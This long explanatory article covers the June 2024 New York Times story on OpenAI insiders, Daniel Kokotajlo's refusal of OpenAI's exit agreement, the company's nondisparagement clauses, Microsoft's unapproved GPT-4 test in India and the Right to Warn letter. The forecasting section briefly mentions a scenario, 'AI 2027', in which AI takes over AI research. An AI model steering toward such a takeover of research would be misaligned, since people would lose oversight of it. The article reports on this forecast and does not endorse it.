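# The June 2024 New York Times story on OpenAI insiders and Daniel Kokotajlo

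## OpenAI's exit agreements and the resignations of spring 2024

On 4 June 2024 The New York Times published a story by Kevin Roose in which a group of current and former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, accused the company of recklessness and secrecy. Roose's main source was Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that April and put about $1.7 million of his equity at risk by refusing to sign an exit agreement. On the same day the group released an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which asked AI companies, among other things, to give up such agreements.

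OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In a court filing against Elon Musk, OpenAI (2025) says that Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever launched it, and that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Roose's story defines AGI as a computer program that can do anything a human can. The lab later became a capped-profit company controlled by the nonprofit, whose board could dismiss the chief executive. Altman, then chief executive, told an interviewer in 2023 that this power was important.

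In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. The directors gave little explanation beyond saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, voted for the removal. Employees protested, and Altman arranged to take most of them with him to Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. Within days he had his job back and most of the old board had resigned. Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part in the firing.

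Kokotajlo left in April 2024. In mid-May, Sutskever and Jan Leike also resigned. They had led the company's "superalignment" team, which worked on managing the risks of very powerful AI. Sutskever posted a warm farewell message. Leike wrote only "I resigned", but some days later he added that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", a remark quoted in the Times story, which the NZ Herald reprinted. Outsiders wondered why people leaving such a prominent company had so little to say about it. In a Vox report, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, Piper (2024) offered the company's exit paperwork as an explanation.

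### What a departing employee had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, as units entitling the holder to future profits. Employees earn equity on a schedule, a process called "vesting", and normally keep what has vested when they leave. But Piper's second story for Vox reported, based on the incorporation documents of the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity, that former employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days of leaving.

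In a general release, an employee ordinarily gives up legal claims against the employer. Someone who read OpenAI's equity terms carefully on joining could reasonably have expected nothing worse. But OpenAI's release also contained a nondisparagement clause, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, including with facts that were already public. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence breached it.

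*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong from around the end of May, quotes some of the agreements' wording. The employee agrees to keep the terms confidential "now and forever" and is liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur" from a breach. The post also interprets a clause against interfering with OpenAI's business relationships as a ban on anything that might damage the company's finances. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had been under one of these agreements, thought this interpretation was too broad and that the clause only stopped people from stealing those relationships. The post's writers added a note that they were not confident he was wrong.

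The terms were odd as well as harsh. A company that wants a departing employee's silence usually pays extra severance for it. Under the agreement that Piper reviewed, the employee signed in exchange for equity he or she had already earned.

In two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination documents expired after seven days, although the equity terms allowed 60. One employee asked for another week and was told the seven-day deadline stood. Another asked for two more weeks, and an OpenAI representative answered that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", adding that this was true for everyone. Seven days is little time to find an employment lawyer and get an opinion on a contract with no end date.

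One former employee found a lawyer and declined to sign the exit agreement. OpenAI then changed its threat, warning him in later documents that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed.

Being excluded from tender offers mattered nearly as much as having units cancelled, because units in a private company can't be sold on a stock market. Holders wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company runs and in which investors buy units from staff. The incorporation documents gave OpenAI "sole and absolute discretion" to reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed, and absolute discretion over who could join a tender. Holders had few other ways to dispose of their units. Beth Barnes, a former employee, wrote in the comments under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that the company had not let her donate her equity or give it to a colleague while she waited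 for a chance to sell. A person shut out of every tender would still own the units, so Altman could truthfully say that OpenAI had taken nothing back.

Former employees whom OpenAI allowed into its tender offers could still face lower limits than current ones. CNBC reported that in at least two offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. At that limit, a former employee with $10 million in units would need five offers to sell them all. With one offer a year, that would take five years, during which they would depend on the company's goodwill to keep selling.

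### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress. In April 2024, he told his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human level. When he left, he received the standard exit paperwork, with the usual warning that he could lose his vested equity if he didn't sign. According to the Times story, he valued the equity at roughly $1.7 million, which was most of what he owned. He refused to sign and was prepared to lose all of it.

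He had given a rougher figure on LessWrong, in a thread that the user simeon_c started to suggest that funders of AI safety work might reward Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo wrote that the equity was hard to value but probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. When a reader asked what the percentage meant, he confirmed that the family would be left with the other 15%. Together, the two figures imply that the family would have had at most $300,000 left.

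The freedom to speak that Kokotajlo kept by giving up the money was limited. Like other employees, he had accepted confidentiality, or nondisclosure, obligations on joining, which barred him from revealing the company's non-public information. These outlasted his job whether or not he signed the exit papers, so he still could not freely describe what he had seen inside. He could voice opinions, criticise OpenAI on the basis of public facts, and tell people that the exit agreement existed. The last of these proved important, because anyone who had signed the agreement would have broken it by confirming that it existed, whereas Piper could name Kokotajlo in her first story as someone who had left without signing.

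Kokotajlo wrote in the thread that he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, but wasn't yet sure what he would want to say and didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. One reader asked whether he might have done more good by keeping the money and donating it. Another replied that a person who has signed such an agreement with a major AI company should probably not hold a leading position in AI safety, especially in policy. By that reasoning, Kokotajlo had kept open a career in the field as well as his right to criticise the company.

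A third reader, who had signed several OpenAI nondisclosure agreements for short jobs and visits, objected to treating all such agreements alike. This reader thought ordinary confidentiality was fine and that the problem was secret nondisparagement. That seems right. Someone who has agreed to protect particular information can still say what they think of the company in general. But if someone has secretly promised never to criticise it, listeners can't learn anything from that person's silence or praise.

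### The apology and the signatures

Piper's first story came out on Friday 17 May, before OpenAI had replied to her. A spokesperson later told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to OpenAI told her that this was a change from the policy as they had understood it. When she put that to the spokesperson, the reply was, "This statement reflects reality."

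On Saturday 18 May Altman posted an apology on social media. He repeated that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity, but conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". In a message to staff leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019. He wrote that his team had noticed it about a month before the message, and he took the blame for how long it had gone on.

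Most of the departing employees in Piper's reporting gave in to the threat of losing their equity, so OpenAI did not need to carry it out against them. The fact that no one had lost equity was therefore a weaker defence than it looked.

Her second story, on 22 May, rested on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Three kinds bear on who knew.

| Document | What it did | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
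| Separation letter | Required a release within 60 days to keep vested units | Jason Kwon; Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
| Exit agreement | Imposed secrecy and lifelong nondisparagement in return for equity already vested | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
| Incorporation documents of the equity holding company, 10 April 2023 | Cancelled units without a release; gave the company discretion over tender offers | Sam Altman |

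Altman's name was the only one on the signature page of the incorporation documents, where it appeared three times. So he had formally approved the company's power to cancel vested equity thirteen months before he wrote that he had not known about it. He had the text and the authority to remove the clause.

Altman's signatures do not prove that he read what he signed, since chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers. They also do not prove that he knew what OpenAI's staff were emailing to departing employees, which is one possible meaning of "this was happening." Gizmodo took the leaked papers to suggest that Altman did know, a somewhat stronger conclusion than the signatures support.

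Still, the innocent explanation is strained. A California employment lawyer told Vox that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", so the term was not boilerplate and somebody had to ask for it. Somebody might also have wondered why departing employees kept signing away their right to criticise the company for no extra pay. When Piper asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the documents without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologised for the distress caused but did not answer directly. Kwon's position was worse than Altman's, because the letter he signed plainly stated the 60-day condition.

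In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its rival Anthropic, contradicted Altman in a declaration submitted in Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Fortune (2025), Markov declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew and how involved he was. This is testimony from one person, employed by a competitor, and it doesn't settle what Altman knew.

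### What OpenAI gave back

On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to its former employees. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the memo's main promise, that OpenAI "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the person had signed the exit agreement. CNBC, which also saw the memo, reported that OpenAI had promised not to enforce the nondisparagement terms or the nonsolicitation terms, which restrict luring away a firm's staff or customers. OpenAI also announced that it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual.

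This should have settled the matter for Kokotajlo, who had not signed. Piper's first story and other early accounts had described him as having to give up the money. OnLabor, a blog on labour law, later wrote more carefully that OpenAI had "initially conditioned" his equity. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who became his lawyer, has since written that the company restored it, so Kokotajlo appears to have kept the $1.7 million he had risked.

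Lessig thought the law had been against OpenAI from the start. He told Gazetteer SF in June 2024 that California treats vested options as wages, and that an employer cannot make a worker sign a new promise to collect wages already earned. However, no court had ruled on OpenAI's agreements, and few people would risk most of their savings to test them in court.

The promise about cancellation did not extend to the tender offers. Asked about them in May, a spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work". The statement did not cover how much a person could sell, or whether someone who had refused to sign could sell at all. In June OpenAI told staff that current and former employees would now take part in the offers equally.

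The terms of OpenAI's December 2024 share sale to the Japanese investor SoftBank were better than before, but they still favoured current employees over former ones. According to Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*, everyone eligible could offer up to $10 million of stock. If sellers offered more than SoftBank wanted, current employees came first, and former employees had a guarantee of only $2 million. This could happen because the eligible stock came to $2 billion and SoftBank had agreed to buy $1.6 billion.

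### Released, or only left alone

The May emails did not all promise the same thing. Releasing someone from a clause ends the obligation, so the company can no longer sue over it. Saying that the company "does not intend to enforce" a clause leaves the contract in place and states only a present intention, which can change if new managers take over or the current ones change their minds. An employee who relied on such a statement might well have a good defence, but would still have to go to court to use it.

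In the comments under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, three former employees described what they received from OpenAI. Jeremy Schlatter had worked there in 2017, when OpenAI was purely a nonprofit, and he had no equity to lose. The email he received released him outright from nondisparagement and nonsolicitation, but from nothing else. Because the secrecy clause still applied, he could not mention the nondisparagement promise, even to say that he had been released from it. He wrote to the human resources department for permission to talk about it, and got it.

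William Saunders, who had left in February 2024, quoted different wording, which said that if he had signed the agreement, OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" it. This assurance covered the whole contract, presumably including the secrecy clause, but it was weaker than the firm release Schlatter had received from part of his agreement.

OpenAI told Barnes informally by email that it would release her from the two provisions in the general release, and that it did not intend to enforce similar provisions in other documents she had signed. She pointed out that her original agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both parties, so the legal standing of the email was unclear.

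The number of people who received any such message was also disputed. The post estimated that over 500 people might have signed the agreements, but found only five who had publicly reported being released. It expressed alarm that some of the others now held senior jobs in government AI institutes or in organisations that test AI models. It asked everyone free of the clause to say so publicly, which would make the silence of the rest more telling.

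In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Piper argued that the low count of public statements meant little, because most people who get a letter from a former employer do not post about it. She wrote that about half a dozen people she had spoken to beforehand had all later told her they were released, that many others had confirmed the same, and that nobody had told her otherwise. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get the email but could get a release by asking. The exceptions she knew of were mutual agreements, including Sutskever's and probably those of the former OpenAI executives who now ran Anthropic. Her evidence is better than a tally of public statements, and it makes a large hidden group of silenced employees unlikely.

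Release from the agreements may not have made former employees feel freer to speak. Lessig represented 15 of them by mid-June, and he told Gazetteer SF that they still worried about liability if they spoke out.

Barnes doubted that the nondisparagement clause had been the main restraint on criticism. When she signed, she assumed it could not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and she had hardly considered that OpenAI might take her equity, which she sold in 2023. People who still held units in May 2024 may have felt the threat more strongly. In her experience, other things did more to keep researchers quiet. Confidentiality duties already ruled out criticism based on what a person had observed inside the company, so the nondisparagement clause added a restriction only where the facts were public. AI companies could also punish critics informally, by being less willing to work with them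 or by making trouble for their friends who still worked there. And many researchers preferred to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. Barnes still wanted the nondisparagement clauses removed, but she also wanted clear protection for employees who report safety concerns, including when the report means disclosing confidential information, and nothing OpenAI had offered in May went that far.

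## What the June 2024 article reported and how its claims have held up

The two broad charges in Kevin Roose's story, *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, were that OpenAI was putting profit and growth first as it tried to build AGI, and that it was using hardball tactics to keep its workers from voicing concerns. Roose counted nine current and former OpenAI employees in the group of insiders. Most of the checkable detail came from Daniel Kokotajlo. Six of the 11 people from OpenAI who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* withheld their names, which left Roose few people to quote.

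### What each claim rested on

The charge that OpenAI used hardball tactics rested on its exit papers, for which Altman had already apologised. Jacob Hilton, one of the letter's signatories, had written publicly that he signed his exit papers "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", in a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced.

In April 2024, Kokotajlo wrote in his resignation email to his team, "The world isn't ready, and we aren't ready." The email proves that he held these views when he left and that he told colleagues before he told a newspaper, but it doesn't establish whether he was right about OpenAI.

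Kokotajlo also said that in 2023 he told Altman the company should "pivot to safety", putting more time and resources into guarding against AI's risks and less into improving its models. He said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed afterward. Kokotajlo was Roose's only source for the conversation, and OpenAI's published reply did not address it.

The claim that little changed is easier to check. On paper, OpenAI made a large change in 2023, when it set up the superalignment team and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz looked into that pledge for The New Yorker in *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* (April 2026), which Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said its real share was between 1% and 2%. When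 Jan Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she told him the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI kept the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by 2023, so as its total compute grew, the share could fall below 20% without breaking the pledge. But that growth could hardly have reduced the share to 1% or 2% within a year. If the four people are right, Kokotajlo's claim that "little changed" was fair, even though OpenAI had announced something that looked like the pivot he wanted.

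In August 2024, Kokotajlo, by then a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that by his own count about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. He thought people were "individually giving up" and did not allege a purge.

William Saunders, a former research engineer at OpenAI, told Roose that when he joined the company he had not signed up for an attitude of putting things out into the world, seeing what happens and fixing them afterwards. This suggests that Kokotajlo was not alone, but Saunders named no product or decision, so nobody could confirm or refute his criticism.

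The line most people remember, that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to AGI, is Kokotajlo's opinion. How reckless a company looks depends on how dangerous one thinks its product is, and Kokotajlo thought OpenAI's was very dangerous. Other insiders have since described a similar shift without calling it reckless. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI at OpenAI until 2024, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products. Under cross-examination, she acknowledged that commercial AI needs a lot of computing power, of the sort Microsoft supplied, but said OpenAI's mission did not necessarily need it.

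Mowshowitz thinks Altman deserved to lose his job, but he judged in *OpenAI #12* that OpenAI had handled its actual releases more responsibly than many competitors, including Meta and xAI, though less responsibly than Anthropic. So calling OpenAI "reckless" is easier to defend when comparing it with what it promised at its founding than with the rest of the industry.

In response, OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest A.I. systems" and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Her statement contested the general picture but none of Kokotajlo's specific claims. The company also pointed to an anonymous integrity hotline for employees, but complaints made through it still go to the company, and the letter's signatories wanted a way to raise concerns outside it.

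### The India test

Kokotajlo's most concrete claim concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft that is separate from OpenAI's board of directors. In a policy document on its most advanced models, Microsoft says the two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one goes to the safety board for review before its first release or before anyone builds it into another product. Microsoft dates the process to 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models reviewed.

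Kokotajlo told Roose that such safeguards rarely seemed to slow anything down. His example was from 2022, when Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he was told Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. He said the board then learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling the system out more widely.

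Roose made clear that this was hearsay, writing that employees "believed" one part and that Kokotajlo "was told" another. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, rejected it, saying the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. The word "predecessor" is odd because, according to Microsoft's own document, the joint board's process had been running since 2021.

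Shaw may have made an innocent mistake. Microsoft had been testing a chatbot in India under the code name Sydney. In early 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company "began testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India in late 2020". Fortune (2023) reported that a user there complained about Sydney in November 2022, months before the chatbot became notorious for declaring its love to Roose in February 2023. Someone at Microsoft who remembered the early tests could have given Shaw an answer that was correct for 2020 but wrong for 2022. This is a guess, and Microsoft may have had a worse reason.

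The denial began to look doubtful in March 2025, when Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal published an account of Altman's firing, drawn from her book on OpenAI. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* summarises her report that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. In her account, one of OpenAI's independent directors heard about the test from an employee after a directors' meeting where Altman had not mentioned it.

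A year later, Farrow and Marantz identified the director in The New Yorker as Tasha McCauley. As she left the meeting, an employee pulled her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the episode "just was kind of completely ignored".

These accounts are not entirely independent. Hagey and The New Yorker evidently describe the same conversation after the same meeting, and may have relied on the same sources. McCauley voted to fire Altman, and Hilton belonged to the group behind the June 2024 letter. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) reports that Campbell also brought up the India test at the trial, but she may have been repeating what colleagues had told her.

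Microsoft's own admission therefore matters most, because the company had strong reasons not to make it. According to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a short piece from the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, Microsoft first denied using GPT-4, then confirmed after The New Yorker's investigation appeared that it had tested the model on Bing in India.

The date of that reversal is uncertain. Madhyamam quotes no statement and names no spokesperson. Its summary is also muddled elsewhere, describing OpenAI as having advised against the test and its leadership as unaware of it. A writer condensing a very long magazine article could easily have presented a reversal mentioned in the article as one that followed it. The NZ Herald's reprint of Roose's story doesn't help, because it preserves the original text and would not include any later update by the Times.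 Microsoft may have corrected itself well before April 2026. The false denial did little harm if Microsoft corrected it within days, but it stood for 22 months if the company waited for The New Yorker's article.

Nor do the accounts agree on what to call the system.

| Account | What ran in India |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, June 2024 | A Bing version that some employees believed contained unreleased GPT-4 |
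| Shaw, June 2024 | No OpenAI model |
| Hagey, March 2025 | Unreleased GPT-4 |
| Farrow and Marantz, April 2026 | "An early version of ChatGPT" |
| Microsoft, as Madhyamam reported it | GPT-4 |
| Campbell, May 2026 | GPT-4 |

The chatbot very probably ran on GPT-4. GPT-4 is a model that can power consumer products such as ChatGPT, so a magazine for general readers might well call a chatbot running on it an early ChatGPT. Mowshowitz, introducing the same passage, writes GPT-4. Shaw's denial is wrong either way, because he had ruled out every OpenAI model.

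Kokotajlo's claim that the safety board did nothing to stop the wider rollout has less support. Hilton's remark is consistent with it, but Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays an earlier Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting a chatbot based on unreleased GPT-4 into Bing. That warning was not a decision by the joint board, and Microsoft went ahead anyway. If Shaw was right that a review took place before the 2023 release, the reviewers did act, because they approved the release. A fair reading is that nobody used the process to halt the rollout, though it is unclear whether anybody tried.

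Two other episodes bear on Kokotajlo's wider complaint about the joint safety board. In winter 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account. Helen Toner, a director, later found that it had approved only one. Altman later reportedly told Murati that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of the model, did not need the safety board's review. OpenAI's top lawyer denied having said so.

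The weakness in these cases was that people could easily bypass the safety board or misreport its decisions. The board had evidently not approved everything, since otherwise Toner would have found three approvals. Kokotajlo's complaint that the safeguards rarely slowed anything down still holds, but the reviewers may deserve less blame than his India story suggests.

### Casey Newton's objection

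On the day the story appeared, the technology journalist Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that readers hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would be disappointed. He said Kokotajlo's "sole specific complaint" was about Bing, and Microsoft denied it. He also complained that people who sign such letters rarely connect their fears to particular products and decisions, or explain what safe development would look like in practice. He preferred a 165-page paper that Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the superalignment team, had published the same day.

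Newton was nearly right about the count. The article also covered the exit agreements and the conversation with Altman, but the India incident was the only specific safety failure in it. He fairly included the letter's explanation that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from saying more. But he paraphrased Kokotajlo's complaint too loosely, as being that Microsoft released the model "without proper testing", when it was that Microsoft tested the model on the public without the approval it needed.

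That difference matters for his larger point. The India story connected a general fear to a particular decision, and it implied a rule for safe development: two companies that have agreed to review a model before its public release should wait for the review.

Microsoft has since reversed its denial, so the denial no longer counts against Kokotajlo. He had passed on a second-hand report about another company's secret test, and the central facts were right. A journalist in June 2024 could not have known this, and Newton was entitled to mention the denial. But he gave it about as much weight as a named former employee's account, and in this case the employee was the better source. The objection is still right that, on the evidence printed that day, one incident run by Microsoft was a narrow basis for accusing OpenAI of recklessness.

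Newton and Roose host Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast, and Kokotajlo was a guest on it that same week. The notes to Hard Fork's *A Conversation With Prime Minister Justin Trudeau of Canada* (2024), released on 7 June, describe the second half as one of Kokotajlo's first public interviews and list both Roose's article and Newton's column as further reading. Newton's friendship with Roose would have inclined him to be kind, so it doesn't discredit his criticism. But the reporter, a prominent critic and the main source were all on one programme within three days, which gave the story more exposure than its evidence alone would have earned.

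The Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023, as Roose's article disclosed, and the case was still in court when the paper reported these accusations against them. A cautious reader in June 2024 might have trusted the India claim less for that reason. There is less reason to do so now that The Wall Street Journal and The New Yorker have reported the same test.

### Kokotajlo's forecasts, then and now

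Roose also reported Kokotajlo's predictions. In an earlier job at an AI safety organisation, Kokotajlo had thought AGI might arrive in 2050. By June 2024 he gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2027. He put his p(doom), the probability that advanced AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, at 70%.

He then moved his expected date later, before moving it earlier again. He went on to lead the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which in April 2025 published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In November 2025 he wrote on social media that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that he now told people around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty.

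A year later, the group's "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026) sharply shortened its estimates. All the authors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab.

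This forecast is for a different milestone from the 2024 one, so it isn't simply a more confident version of it. Replacing the best AI researchers is a narrower achievement than AGI in the article's sense, a program that can do anything a human can. A system could replace those researchers and still be poor at much of the work other people do. The group expects AGI to follow quickly, but that is a separate prediction that could be wrong even if the first is right.

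The update also gives a figure for a broader milestone, which makes a better comparison. Its authors see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is harder to meet than Roose's definition in one respect, since AI must beat top experts rather than match an ordinary person, but "virtually all" is slightly less demanding than "anything". Allowing for these differences, Kokotajlo's 50% by 2027 falls in the middle of the group's current range.

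Kokotajlo's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 has a year left to run, and it is hard to prove wrong because he gave the same odds to AGI not arriving by then. It looks more reasonable in December 2026 than it did at the end of 2025, when he had himself moved away from it. His 70% estimate of the danger has no deadline. The danger depends on how people build and govern these systems as well as on when they arrive, so AGI arriving in 2027 would not show that the estimate was right.

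## The Right to Warn letter and the arguments over it

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the letter that Kokotajlo's group published, asks every company building advanced AI to make the same promises about how it will treat staff who raise concerns. It lists risks ranging from entrenched inequality and misinformation to human extinction, but it gives no dates or probabilities, includes none of Kokotajlo's forecasts, and accuses no company by name.

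According to AIWI, an initiative that supports AI whistleblowers, the group formed around Kokotajlo after he revealed on LessWrong that he had not signed OpenAI's exit agreement. He was one of its organisers. Roose presented the letter as the group's programme in his article, which came out the same day.

In the letter, the signatories asked companies to give up nondisparagement clauses for criticism about risk, but accepted that confidentiality agreements would continue, with exceptions. In his summary, as the NZ Herald reprinted it, Roose incorrectly wrote that the former employees wanted an end to both nondisparagement and nondisclosure agreements. Kokotajlo told Roose that he wanted lawmakers to regulate the industry. The signatories complained that government oversight was weak, but addressed all four demands to companies.

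### The signatories

Thirteen people signed the letter, 11 of them current or former OpenAI employees. Five former employees signed by name: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six signed anonymously, and four of them still worked at OpenAI. The remaining two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Roose wrote of nine current and former OpenAI employees, two fewer than the letter lists. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

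Nanda, who had worked at Anthropic before DeepMind, was the only signatory to give his name while still employed at one of these labs. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #8*, Nanda wrote that he had nothing to warn about at either company and no specific criticism of how they treated whistleblowers. He signed because he thought any lab trying to build AGI "must prove itself worthy of public trust" and wanted to make clear that the letter was not only about OpenAI. Having no complaint presumably made it easier for him to sign openly. Kokotajlo told Roose that the current OpenAI employees withheld their names because they feared retaliation.

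### The argument and the gap in the law

The signatories' argument runs as follows:

1. AI companies know things the public doesn't about what their systems can do, how good their safeguards are and how likely various harms are.
2. They have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, so the public can't count on all of them to share this information voluntarily.
3. Governments can compel them to share only some of it, and civil society can compel nothing.
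4. Current and former employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account.
5. Confidentiality agreements stop those employees from taking their concerns to anyone except the company.
6. Ordinary whistleblower law doesn't help enough, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

The signatories also doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome the financial incentives. OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had tried and failed to remove Altman, was the best-known example.

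Hilton illustrated the claim about whistleblower law, the least obvious step in the argument, with an example in a thread that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI has a voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, for assessing whether its models are dangerous. Hilton thought it was well drafted, but worried that commercial pressure might leave the teams applying it without enough time. If OpenAI released a model before those teams finished, it would have broken its own commitment, but in 2024 no general American law required it to run the tests. An employee who told a regulator would therefore not be reporting a crime, and one who told a newspaper would be breaching a confidentiality agreement. The employee could only complain to OpenAI, which had itself decided to release the model.

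Ordinary whistleblower protections might still apply when a company breaks a public safety promise, because it may have misled its customers or investors, which can be illegal. But the employee would have to risk their job on that legal theory, and it would not help if the company had made no public promise. The rule that Microsoft apparently broke in the India test was an agreement between two companies, so an OpenAI employee who wanted to expose the breach in 2022 would have been reporting misconduct but probably not a crime.

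California has since passed a law with some protections for AI whistleblowers, though Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed it. In August 2026, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, were still asking Congress for better protection, citing the same gap the signatories had identified.

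Lawrence Lessig's argument centred on that gap. Lessig had represented Frances Haugen, who leaked internal documents from Facebook. After the Vox report on the exit agreements, he offered to represent Kokotajlo for free, and Kokotajlo sent others to him. In an opinion article for CNN, which Mowshowitz summarises, Lessig argued that the risks of AI could be catastrophic and that workers should be able to warn the public about them. Workers have a right to report illegal conduct, but that right doesn't cover unsafe conduct that is legal. He therefore called on OpenAI and other companies to adopt the letter's pledge. Mowshowitz also concluded that even a safety law that is hard to enforce has some value, because it gives employees something they can lawfully report.

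Lessig also looked beyond voluntary promises. A week after the CNN article, he told Gazetteer SF that he was considering both litigation and legislation. By November 2024, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI workers seek whistleblower cover expose emerging threats* (2024), he was calling for more direct government regulation because he thought companies were poorly equipped to govern themselves.

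### The four principles

The principles differ mainly in what an employee could disclose and to whom. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders explained how he understood each one. He defined confidential information as anything non-public about a company, including trade secrets but also internal discussions and details of safety systems that would give a competitor no advantage.

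The Right to Warn letter asks AI companies not to make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism about risk, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. This commitment would cover opinions and public facts, and it is a direct response to OpenAI's exit agreements.

An **anonymous channel** would let current and former employees take concerns, including confidential details, to the company's board, to regulators and to an independent body with relevant expertise. It would have to be "verifiably anonymous", so that staff need not take the company's word for it. Saunders's example of a bad channel is a phone line to a single director who can tell who is calling and may want to keep the matter quiet. In his good example, the concern goes at the same time to every director, to a regulator where relevant, and to a technical expert in government. The independent body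 would keep the details secret but could announce that it had received several complaints about an issue and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly.

**Open criticism.** Employees could also raise concerns about risk publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. Saunders imagined a company whose staff openly tell each other that they don't care whether its AI makes fair decisions. This principle would let an employee repeat that outside the company, since it reveals nothing about how the technology works, whereas a broad confidentiality agreement would forbid it.

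Under the principle on public disclosure, a company would promise not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information related to a concern "after other processes have failed". On Saunders's reading, this covers all such information, even trade secrets. The signatories accepted that employees should not release confidential details unnecessarily, and that they should first try an adequate anonymous channel once one exists. Until then, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public". "Retain" is an odd word, since the signatories had just complained that confidentiality agreements denied them this freedom.

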